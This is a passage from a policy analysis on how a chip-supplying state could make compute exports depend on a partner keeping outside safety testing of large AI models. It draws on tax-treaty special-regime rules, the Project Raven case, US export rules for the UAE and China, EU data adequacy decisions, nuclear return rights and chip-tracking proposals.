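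The definition in Louie's paper has several parts, most of which have a counterpart for safety rules.

| A special tax regime | A possible counterpart for safety rules |
| --- | --- |
| Is a statute, regulation or administrative practice | The same, including unpublished orders |
| Favours income that is easy to move, such as interest and royalties, over income from ordinary sales | Favours activities that are easy to move, such as training runs |
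| In the case of royalties, does not tie the benefit to research done in the partner state | Admits companies that register in a zone but work elsewhere |
| Should result in a tax rate below a set threshold | Removes or weakens a named duty |
| Does not mainly serve pension funds, charities or certain investment funds | Is not on an agreed list of harmless exemptions |
| Has been the subject of consultation and formal notice by the other state | The same, with a shorter wait |

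The definition covers regimes that existed before the treaty as well as later ones, and it includes rules that are neutral only in their wording. Louie gives the example of a tax office whose routine rulings set a low rate for all of a company's income but go to companies that earn mostly interest. P's equivalent might be a zone licence that is open to every business but attracts only AI developers.

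The tax threshold is 15% or 60% of the source state's general company tax rate, whichever is lower. When the Treasury published the model treaty, the US federal rate was 35%, so the threshold for a partner's regime was 15%. Congress has since cut the rate to 21%, which lowers the threshold to 12.6%. A supplier should be wary of copying a standard that changes with its own law. The United States has no federal duty to test AI models, so a clause that held P to 60% of the American standard would require no testing.

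The procedure for identifying a regime changed during drafting. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 1327* observed that the 2015 draft appeared to apply automatically, without either state having to notify the other or its own taxpayers. Others complained that the definition was too broad for companies to know when they would lose benefits. The Treasury narrowed the definition and added a procedure under which the source state must consult the partner, send it a diplomatic note and publish a notice. The regime counts only from 30 days after publication. This gives companies more certainty, but it also lets them use a regime without losing benefits until the other state finds it and completes these steps.

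There is little evidence on how well the provisions work, because the model treaty is only a starting point for negotiations. Jones Day's *Treasury Publishes Updated Model Income Tax Treaty* (2016) reports that the OECD adopted draft proposals based on the 2015 version in its work on treaty abuse. But *The Special Tax Regimes Clause in the 2016 U.S. Model*, an article in Intertax, notes that the clause departs from the approach most states take. A supplier can borrow the drafting but has no examples to cite of partners that abandoned their regimes because of it.

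### Where the comparison with tax breaks down

Tax relief is a recurring benefit. If the United States discovers a regime in March, it can require the payer, who is on US territory, to withhold tax from payments made later that year. A supplier that discovers Z's exemption after delivering 20,000 chips has no similar leverage over C. It has to apply its test before shipment, or attach the condition to something C will keep needing, such as the next order or access to a hosted model.

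Mistakes are also harder to undo with AI than with tax. A state that grants tax relief to the wrong company loses money, which it may be able to recover with interest. If C releases the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies. The tax model's 30-day wait would be too risky, since C could finish and release a model in that time. The supplier would need to suspend deliveries while it consulted P.

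A tax rate is also a single number that officials can compare across countries, while safety duties have no common unit. A supplier can check fairly easily whether P has removed a duty, but will struggle to judge whether a substitute is 60% as strict. An AI clause will therefore be easier to apply if it protects one specific duty, such as outside testing before deployment, rather than "safety" in general.

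### Project Raven

A condition can also fail because someone else takes over the work. Project Raven was a hacking operation that American contractors ran for the UAE's government. CyberPoint, a Baltimore company, worked on it under a *technical assistance agreement*, a State Department permission to supply military services abroad. According to a Reuters investigation cited in *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), the agreement allowed CyberPoint to help the UAE collect and analyse communications inside and outside the country, but not to target Americans.

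In late 2015 and early 2016 the UAE moved the contracts to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise, so it hired CyberPoint's American managers at higher pay. They kept working in the same building, at the same terminals. CyberPoint had warned one of them, Marc Baier, that he would need his own authorisation, but he never applied for one. The State Department says it would have refused to approve some of the work.

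The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the formal charge against Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, alleges that the three also obtained restricted material from former colleagues at the American company. At DarkMatter they built systems that could break into a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything.

The men settled in September 2021 under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. They admitted the facts, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept the agreement's terms. They agreed to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, never to seek a US security clearance, and never to work for the UAE's security agencies or their hacking contractors. The State Department separately barred Baier for three years from dealings covered by its arms export rules.

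American law did apply to the activity itself in one respect. Any American who supplies a military service abroad needs approval, whoever the employer is, and this made the three men liable. But the ban on targeting Americans was a condition of CyberPoint's agreement, and DarkMatter had no agreement that could impose such conditions.

Former team members told Reuters that the forbidden targeting had begun under CyberPoint, so the move to DarkMatter was not its only cause. A condition that nobody checks can be broken even while the original licensee is in charge. Van Grack and Folio think this history helps explain the lenient settlement. Prosecutors had to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law, and the men could have argued that their new work resembled work they had believed was lawful.

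P could repeat the manoeuvre by having a new company hire C's engineers and take over its data centre. Chips are somewhat easier to control than services because they remain subject to US export rules whoever holds them. Rented computing power, hosted models and expert help are more like CyberPoint's services. A supplier should therefore attach the testing duty to the training and release of the model, and require C to pass the duty on to any successor. The US prosecutors took this approach when they extended the men's job bans to any "associated, related, or successor entities". However, they had three Americans to charge, and C may not employ any, so a supplier may not be able to rely on similar prosecutions.

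### Conditions already written for AI

In January 2026, the United States published an unusually detailed set of conditions for chip sales to China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would refuse applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review if the exporter certified a list of facts. The policy covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit, so it also included the less powerful H100.

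Some of the conditions protected American buyers. For example, exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received. The conditions on use and security were closer to what a safety-minded supplier needs:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and no restricted party will get remote access to them.
- The exporter submits a description of how the recipient checks its own customers, and of the site's physical security.
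- The exporter lists intended remote customers who are located in, or ultimately owned from, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- If the recipient rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory checks a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

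The condition on weights is the most useful precedent because it applies to what the chips produce. If P's equivalent applied to C, a customer could not train a model on C's chips and give the weights to an undisclosed company without permission.

The laboratory checks only whether the chips are as powerful as the exporter claims, and no condition requires anyone to test a model. But the rules on the laboratory's independence would suit model testers too. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale, it can earn nothing from the export except its testing fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. P could use the same rules to stop C from hiring a tester that C partly owns.

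The exporter has to vouch for how a foreign customer will behave after delivery. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a customer's signed promise won't protect an exporter who has evidence that it is probably false. The law firm suggests periodically collecting new certificates from the customer. These conditions apply only if the exporter needs a licence. If P is a friendly country to which the exporter can ship without one, C could receive the same class of chip without promising anything about the weights.

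Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 put their conditions in a private contract. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and a binding assurance agreement, which the companies had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement covers security and the responsible development and use of AI. Its full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires anyone to test models before release. The terms on use reported in the press mainly concern who the customers are. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that if G42 broke its assurances, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

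Arbitration abroad helps a supplier worried about special regimes, because a new exemption in the partner's law would not cancel a promise C had made in a contract under foreign law. But a company has to enforce that promise. Microsoft owns part of G42, and Smith joined its board, so Microsoft would lose money by punishing G42 severely. A supplier government that relied on such a contract should obtain the right to enforce it directly.

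### An illustrative clause

The following clause for P and C is an invented example. It draws on the tax provisions and is meant to avoid the gap that Project Raven exposed.

1. **Duty.** Anyone who uses the supplied chips for any part of training a model that takes more than 10^26 operations in total must have it tested, by a tester whom both states have approved, before putting it to use inside or outside the company. The licensee must bind its customers and successors to this duty by contract.
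2. **Special regime.** A special regime is any law, order, licence or administrative practice in P, whenever made, that removes, suspends or weakens this duty for particular places, bodies or uses, or keeps inspectors from enforcing it.
3. **Tolerated exemptions.** The following are not special regimes:
   - relief from fees, taxes or filing formalities;
   - an exemption for models that P's armed forces or intelligence services use exclusively for defence or national security;
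   - one supervised trial of up to six months, without release of the model;
   - an exemption whose beneficiary has accepted the duty in paragraph 1 under a contract that the supplier state can enforce outside P.
4. **Look-through test.** The supplier state may stop supply if a special regime benefits the licensee, its owner, its successor, or anyone who uses the chips or on whose behalf someone else uses them.
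5. **Purpose test.** The supplier state may also stop supply if it is reasonable to conclude that avoiding the test was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. The licensee can prevent this by showing that the model will face an equally strict test.
6. **Burden of proof.** Before each delivery, and before each training run for a model covered by paragraph 1, the licensee must show who will use the chips and that no special regime benefits them. If it cannot, the supplier state may presume that one does.

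The sixth paragraph resembles the January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, under which BIS presumptively denies applications that lack the required certification.

### Trying to escape the clause

Suppose C had its registered office in P's capital when it received its licence, and then re-registered in Z. The free-zone statute removes the testing duty there, so it is a special regime under paragraph 2, even though it was written twenty years ago without large AI models in mind. The supplier can stop further deliveries without asking why C moved. If C moved only for lower taxes, it can keep its supply by accepting the duty under an enforceable contract, as paragraph 3 allows, and it loses little by signing if it intends to test its models anyway.

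*A ministry might take over as operator* of the data centre, with C's engineers working for it as contractors. A clause copied from tax treaties would work poorly here, because government bodies qualify automatically under those treaties. Under the illustrative clause, P's economy ministry would have to get its models tested, as any company would. The defence ministry would be exempt for models it used only for defence. If it later let C sell such a model to the public, the exemption would end and the model would have to be tested.

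The supplier has deliberately accepted this gap, and the ministry could exploit it fully. A supplier that finds the gap too wide should object before the ministry takes over. If C received the chips under a US licence that did not cover the ministry, the change of end user would need authorisation. After the handover, the supplier could refuse to supply more chips, but it could hardly prosecute a friendly state's defence ministry.

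C might also test all its own models and *rent its chips to an exempt body*, such as a research institute that P's law exempts from testing. The special tax regime provisions would not cover this arrangement, because they apply only between connected parties and C does not own the institute. Paragraph 4 covers it because the institute uses the chips. The supplier could stop supplying C unless the institute accepted the testing duty by contract.

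The institute could make this harder by renting from two operators and performing 6 × 10^25 operations with each. Neither operator would see a run above 10^26. The duty in paragraph 1 would still apply because it depends on the model's total operations, but C would have to ask the institute where else it was training. The burden of proof gives C a reason to ask but can't ensure that the institute answers truthfully.

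### Bright lines or purposes

A *bright-line test* depends on a fact that both sides can check, such as an ownership share or a number of operations. C can tell in advance whether it passes, and P can see that the supplier treats P's companies like everyone else's. Officials do not have to prove anyone's motives, which was the difficulty prosecutors faced in Project Raven.

Companies can also plan around a bright line. If half-ownership is the limit, an investor can buy 49%. C could end a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and release a model almost as capable as one that must be tested. A purpose test helps with the 49% stake if other facts suggest that the investor is in control. It helps less with the shorter training run, because a company that stays below a threshold may be obeying the rule. If models just below 10^26 are dangerous, the two states should lower the threshold.

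Bright lines can also be needlessly harsh on companies that narrowly miss them. Under some older US tax treaties, a company could lose all relief and face the full 30% withholding tax if its foreign owners were entitled to slightly less relief than it was claiming. The 2016 Model removed this "cliff effect", as the Treasury called it, by letting the company have the less generous rate available to its owners. Similarly, a supplier could offer C a hosted model instead of chips if C failed one of the tests.

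Purpose tests are harder to avoid because they cover arrangements the drafters did not foresee, but they also give officials more discretion. After the abrupt US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, P might reasonably fear that a supplier would use a purpose test as a pretext in an unrelated dispute. Under the illustrative clause, C would find it hard to prove it had no bad purpose, but it could escape the clause by showing that its model would face an equally strict test. The supplier could reassure P further by promising written reasons and review by an independent panel.

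For AI chips, the best approach is probably a bright-line definition of a special regime, backed up by a purpose test. The supplier should apply both before delivery. Wrongly suspecting C at that stage would delay its chips by a few weeks, but if the supplier applied the purpose test a year later, C could already have trained two models.

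## Guarding against changes in a partner's law after the agreement

A partner state can sign a well-drafted agreement, receive its chips and then change its law. The illustrative clause covers exemptions "whenever made", so an exemption added after signing breaches the supplier's terms just as an existing one would. The supplier can respond by withholding any chips it has not yet delivered, but after delivery it needs some other form of leverage.

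### How bargaining power shifts

The economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the *obsolescing bargain* in 1971, writing about mining and oil companies operating abroad. A government offers such a company low taxes to attract it, but can raise them once the mine is running because the company can't move the mine. An AI supplier is in much the same position once it has delivered the chips, because P still has to keep its testing duty in force for years.

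The shift is smaller if P expects to need more chips. C will want newer ones within a few years, and P may have built a power station that has no use except to supply the data centre. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an extreme case. It plans a 5-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi and has started with 1 gigawatt, so most of the chips are still to come. Its ambassador in Washington said in May 2026 that the country was "all-in on American tech" and not hedging, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). A government in that position has much more reason to avoid annoying its supplier than one that only ever wanted 20,000 chips.

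A partner may also breach the agreement unintentionally. A new defence minister, for example, might widen an exemption without knowing that a chip agreement depends on its limits. The protective terms should therefore apply without anyone having to prove bad faith.

### Losing benefits when the law changes

The 2016 US Model tax treaty has rules on special tax regimes for narrow exemptions, and a separate Article 28 for broader changes of law. According to KPMG (2016), Article 28 applies when a fundamental change in one state's corporate tax system calls the treaty's original balance into question. A state triggers it by cutting its general company tax rate below 15% or 60% of the other state's rate, whichever is lower, or by exempting substantially all the foreign income of its resident companies.

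Before any benefits end, the two states must consult about amending the treaty, as the US Treasury Department (2016) explains. If the talks make no progress, the state that did not change its law can announce that it will stop applying the articles on dividends, interest, royalties and other income. Six months after a public notice, companies in both states lose the benefit of those articles, but the rest of the treaty stays in force.

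An AI supplier would need to adapt this clause. P's parliament can exempt every company in Z without changing the general testing duty, so the clause has to cover a single exemption as well as repeal. Six months is also far too long to wait, so the supplier should suspend deliveries on the day the exemption becomes law and consult afterwards.

There is a good case for making the suspension automatic. If officials have to decide, diplomats will ask them not to offend a friendly government, and exporters will bring up the money they are owed. An automatic clause removes that decision, and P's parliament knows the consequence before it votes. The drawback is that a badly drafted but harmless law could also stop deliveries. A joint committee could then lift the suspension within a couple of weeks if the exemption turns out not to affect testing.

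P should also have to send the supplier any relevant bill before voting on it. EU member states already send the European Commission drafts of technical rules for products and online services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. P's duty would also have to cover ministerial orders and zone licences, since officials can issue those without parliament.

### Periodic review and expiry

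The EU has long judged whether other countries' data protection laws stay strict enough. Companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU once the European Commission has found its data protection adequate. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the Commission must monitor these countries and review each decision at least every four years. If a country's protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must amend, suspend or repeal its decision.

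The Commission has been slow to act against an important partner. In 2000 it approved the Safe Harbour scheme for transfers of personal data to American companies. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance in 2013, the Commission began talks with Washington but left the scheme in force. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of the scheme. It held that the Commission must check periodically whether a finding of adequate protection is still justified, and that national regulators must examine complaints even while the finding stands.

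The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until July 2020, when the Court struck it down in a second case involving Schrems. The Court found that US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective remedy in the United States. The Court gave companies no grace period. In 2022 the US government restricted its surveillance by executive order and set up a new body to hear complaints, and the Commission approved transfers again the following year.

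This is somewhat encouraging for a supplier, because the threat of losing a benefit persuaded even a country as powerful as the United States to act. But it took seven years and two court judgments, and both cases arose from private complaints. An AI agreement could give outsiders a similar role by letting C's competitors in P, or model testers, ask an independent panel to examine a new exemption. The supplier would then not have to rely on its own diplomats to raise the issue.

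The Commission's 2021 decision on the United Kingdom contained a *sunset clause*, which ends a permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The UK had just left the EU and was free to loosen its law, so the Commission approved data transfers for only four years. It also excluded data transferred for immigration control, because British law exempted immigration control from some data protection rights. A supplier could make a similar exception for P by approving chips for companies outside Z while withholding them from companies inside it.

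When the British decision was due to expire in June 2025, the UK Parliament was still finishing a bill that changed its data law. The Commission extended the decision by six months, examined the finished act, and in December renewed its approval until December 2031. The sunset clause gave the Commission a reason to look closely at the new law before renewing. But the extension also suggests that the Commission was reluctant to let transfers lapse, and a partner that senses this will not worry much about the expiry date.

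Under a sunset clause, permission ends on a set date unless both sides agree to renew it, whereas after an ordinary review it continues if they can't agree. Sunset clauses suit services that C uses every day, such as a hosted model or rented computing power. An expiry date on permission to buy chips stops further shipments but doesn't affect the chips already in Z.

### The right to demand goods back

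Nuclear suppliers have a remedy for goods they have already delivered. Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a cooperation agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must give the United States the right to demand the return of its nuclear material and equipment if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its agreement on international inspections. The right also covers plutonium and certain kinds of uranium that the partner has produced with the equipment.

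Congress wrote these conditions into the law in 1978, four years after India exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. American heavy water had helped run the reactor. India had promised to use it for peaceful purposes and maintained that the explosion was peaceful.

The 2009 agreement with the UAE is stricter than the statute requires. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and a breach lets the United States stop cooperating and demand its goods back. The UAE also had to bring a tougher inspection agreement into force before the United States would license nuclear exports to it. Enriching uranium would still breach the agreement even if the UAE later changed its domestic law to allow it. P's testing duty likewise needs to be in the international agreement as well as in P's statute.

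Chips are much easier to return than reactors. C's 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers, which a few dozen lorries could carry away. The supplier should expect to pay for any it takes back. The US agreement with India, which took effect in 2008, provides for compensation at fair market value if either side requires the return of its goods. An offer to buy the chips back would also make it harder for P to call the demand confiscation.

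The precedent is good evidence that states will sign such a term, but it is no evidence that they will comply, because the United States does not seem ever to have used its right of return. P would have to let the lorries in to collect the chips. Their return would prevent the next untested model, but it would not remove the weights of models that C had already trained on them, which are the equivalent of plutonium here. C could promise to delete the weights, but nobody could prove that it had kept no copy.

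The US chip rules are weaker. Their closest equivalent to a change-of-law clause is the part of the November 2026 rule that covers later changes of use. That part concerns Chinese and other D:5 customers, and it does not appear to give BIS a right to take the chips back.

### The US rule for the UAE

In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE access to AI chips under a published rule and set an expiry date for part of that access. The rule grew out of a technology cooperation framework the two countries agreed in May 2025, during President Trump's visit there. The framework included the 1-gigawatt first stage of the Abu Dhabi site, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Later in 2025 the US government approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The UAE announced in May 2026 that its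 first Nvidia chips had arrived.

The UAE also signed an intergovernmental assurance agreement. According to Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, this led to a "regulated technology environment" that guards against physical diversion and unauthorised remote use. He said in July that the companies would keep it despite the UAE's new status. This is the company's own account of its controls, and the July rule does not make approval conditional on keeping them.

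#### Who gets what

When BIS moved the UAE into group A:5, it also took the country off US lists of concern for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, and it wrote its list of approved recipients into the regulations. The rule's text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, treats them quite differently:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | When the permission ends |
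| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | No date |
| State-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Licence needed unless BIS lists them by name | Depends on the licence or listing |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Eight US companies and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | No date |
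| MGX, an Emirati AI investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Depends on the licence |

Leaving out state-owned companies stops an Emirati ministry from buying a company that BIS has never vetted and so qualifying it for chips. The exporter must also check that *every* end user is approved, so the armed forces can't receive chips and hand them to a contractor without a licence.

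This order of trust is odd for safety rules, though, because a supplier that copied the rule for P would give permission with no end date to the armed forces, the users most likely to be exempt from testing.

Approval does not override BIS's separate rules on end uses and end users, so a listed company would still need a licence if its data centre was going to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the November rule allows. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

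#### 6 April or 10 April

G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027. BIS gives that date in the introduction to the published rule and again in a note to the list itself. Most accounts, including Steptoe and Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, give the same date, but Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, quote the rule as saying 10 April.

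The dates probably differ because the 270 days are counted from different days. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026, and 270 days later is 6 April. It appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July, and 270 days after that is 10 April. An exporter should use the earlier date.

#### Becoming a US company

BIS says in its introduction that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they will have to apply again to keep their approval, but it doesn't define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists said they had never seen such a condition and couldn't tell whether G42 would have to register in an American state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or put its sensitive work under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

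The note to the list doesn't mention the condition. Under the note, approval ends on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so on a literal reading G42 could become American and still need that notice to keep its approval. The safest route might be a sale to one of the eight approved US companies, because their approval extends to their subsidiaries.

A condition on a company's nationality is hard for the partner's parliament to undo, and US courts would have jurisdiction over an American parent company. But the condition doesn't regulate the company's conduct. G42 could become a US company, keep its data centres in Abu Dhabi and release untested models from them. If a supplier is going to set a deadline for meeting such a demanding condition, it could ask for the testing duty itself.

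#### What the November rule changed

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule tightened access for the UAE. Holland & Knight list the UAE under new licence requirements, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats the requirement as carried over from July. A&O Shearman's description fits the practical effect better. In July, BIS relied partly on a worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. It was enforcing that requirement for only some destinations. In November it abolished the requirement and named the UAE in a narrower replacement. The approved recipients kept their exemption, and the April deadline did not change.

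The November rule does make that deadline less worrying. If G42's approval lapses, American exporters will have to apply for licences before shipping to the company, but BIS now presumes that it will approve applications for the UAE.

Such a lapse could even help a supplier concerned about safety, because once G42 needed licences again, officials could make testing a condition of each one.

#### Saudi Arabia's licence

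Saudi Arabia started in the same position as the UAE, but it is not on a list like the one the UAE is on. June Park told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi permission is a licence that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user, and that it "may be ephemeral".

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the UAE's status as strictly administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the July rule without public consultation and put it into effect four days before the Federal Register published it. BIS could probably remove G42 from the list just as quickly.

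The political difference is larger, because officials can revoke a Saudi licence by writing to one exporter, whereas downgrading the UAE requires a published rule. Publishing it would show the world that they no longer trust an ally that hosts American forces. A safety-minded supplier should prefer the Saudi arrangement for C, because it can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it over a single breach. P will prefer the Emirati arrangement because it gives the supplier less control. The supplier could offer P listed status later, after P's testing law has worked for several years, and include a term that ends the status if P creates a special regime.

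The July rule has no change-of-law clause. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), find it unclear what the United States got in return for the UAE's new status. The UAE wanted that status badly, so the United States missed a good opportunity to ask for such a clause.

### A defence exemption in month 14

Suppose the supplier sends P its chips in four batches of 5,000, at months 0, 6, 12 and 18. In month 14, P's parliament exempts "defence users" from outside testing and lets the defence minister decide who they are. The minister names C as one the same week. The illustrative clause allows an exemption for models that the armed forces use exclusively for defence. P's exemption goes further because it depends on the user rather than the model's purpose.

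| Month | Event | Chips in Z | Chips the supplier still holds | Time for 10^26 operations on the chips in Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First batch | 5,000 | 15,000 | About 19 months |
| 6 | Second batch | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nine and a half months |
| 12 | Third batch | 15,000 | 5,000 | A little over six months |
| 14 | Defence exemption | 15,000 | 5,000 | A little over six months |
| 18 | Fourth batch, if the supplier sends it | 20,000 | None | A little under five months |

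The supplier can withhold the last 5,000 of the 20,000 chips. If C starts a training run on the day of the exemption and its chips run at 40% of their rated speed, it will finish in month 20, about 18 days later than if the last batch had arrived on time and joined the run. Withholding the chips will hurt C's business over the years, but it will hardly delay the untested model.

Smaller early batches would work better. The supplier could send 1,000 chips at months 0, 6 and 12, and the other 17,000 at month 18. C would then have 3,000 chips when the exemption passed and would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. P would object that C had paid for a data centre but would have only enough chips for a laboratory until month 18. The supplier could meet that objection by renting C computing power in the supplier's own territory until the large batch arrives, since it can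 stop the rental at any time.

P can still wait for the last delivery under this schedule. If parliament passes the exemption in month 19, the supplier has no chips left to withhold under either plan. The supplier needs to be able to withhold something that C will go on using. Hosted models are the best candidate, because the developer can suspend all of C's access on the day of the exemption, whether that falls in month 2 or month 40.

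The supplier could also tie the batches to events, for example by releasing the large batch only after P's regulator has supervised a complete outside test of one of C's models. P would then have to show that its law works before it received most of the chips. With 3,000 chips, C can't train a model above 10^26 operations in time, so the two states would have to choose a smaller model for the trial.

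### Sovereignty and reciprocal terms

P may object that a foreign government should not tell its parliament how to legislate. The supplier can answer that P's parliament is still free to exempt anyone it likes, though the supplier may stop selling if it does. States regularly accept this kind of bargain, as Canada did when it tightened its law to recover its arms-export exemption.

The answer is fairly good for chips that P hasn't received, but weaker for services it already depends on. If P's hospitals run on a hosted model, threatening to switch it off over an exemption in Z is close to coercion. The supplier should direct the suspension at C and others who benefit from the exemption, and give everyone else time to find a replacement. By this standard, the American condition on G42 is more intrusive than a testing duty. According to EnterpriseAM, Emirati leaders must choose between keeping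 control of a national technological showpiece and keeping its chips.

P could also point out that suppliers change their own rules. When the United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it promised a replacement. In July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis, the official in charge of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace it, yet the rule on remote access followed four months later. That same year, the United States also loosened the terms for some chip sales to China and issued the sudden order against Anthropic's models.

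So P has grounds to ask for promises in return, and the precedents include some. Article 28 of the model tax treaty applies to a change of law in either state. In an agreed minute to its 2009 nuclear agreement with the UAE, the United States said the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave other Middle Eastern states without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own.

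One feature of Article 28 would backfire. When one state invokes it, the affected articles cease to apply in both. If the supplier broke its side of an AI agreement and P's obligations lapsed as a result, C would be free of the testing duty while keeping its chips. P should get money or replacement capacity instead. The reciprocal terms might be:

- The supplier gives 90 days' notice before tightening its licensing rules for P, except in an emergency.
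- After an emergency suspension, it gives written reasons within two weeks and submits to review by an independent panel.
- If it withholds chips for a reason the agreement doesn't list, it refunds C and pays for equivalent computing power elsewhere.
- Developers in the supplier state face the same outside test above 10^26 operations.

The last term would be the hardest for the United States to accept, because it has no federal testing requirement. It would also do the most to answer P's complaint. A partner whose companies face stricter rules than their American competitors has an ongoing reason to create exemptions, and that reason disappears if both sides test.

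The United States could keep its power to stop supply and agree only to a penalty for using it outside the agreed grounds. That would address the objection, which officials may raise, that no government can promise to limit its own power over national security. A promise from BIS alone would give P little protection, since BIS can rewrite its regulations in a day, so P should ask for a treaty or a statute. Congress would have to approve either one, and P might wait years for its chips, so a partner in a hurry will probably settle for a promise from BIS.

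## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

When P's parliament exempts zone Z from outside testing, the supplier can usually read about it in P's official journal. The supplier will find it much harder to learn that company C has released a model without the test it promised. It needs separate evidence to find out whether the chips are where they should be, who is using them, and whether C is keeping the safety rule.

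### Where the chips are

The oldest way to check compliance is to visit the recipient. BIS has export control officers abroad who make *end-use checks* to confirm that a recipient exists and has the goods. There have been only about a dozen of these officers in recent years, and they need the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company onto its Unverified List, and a company on that list loses its licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS starts moving it onto the Entity List. P would therefore put C's supply at risk by keeping officers out of Z, though C could do most of a large training run in those 120 days.

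An officer can check a random sample of servers instead of every chip. Suppose C has secretly moved 95 of its 2,500 servers elsewhere, with a combined computing power of about the threshold in the November 2026 rule. If the officer picks 80 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers, there is a more than 95% chance that at least one will be missing. This works only if the officer chooses the numbers and C has no time to bring the servers back.

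Software can check a chip's location between visits. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and receives the answer four thousandths of a second later, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 mechanisms, cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

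Nvidia already has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install a program on their servers that reads data about each chip and sends it to Nvidia. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

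The tool would be of limited use for C. If C only trains its own models, it may not count as a neocloud. The cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on Nvidia's two newest generations but not on the H100's generation, so C could more easily feed the program false readings. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

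#### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require a check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia made its own tool compulsory two weeks later, which makes Foster's account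 easier to believe.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. This greatly improves the act's chances, since the defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law at the time of the report.

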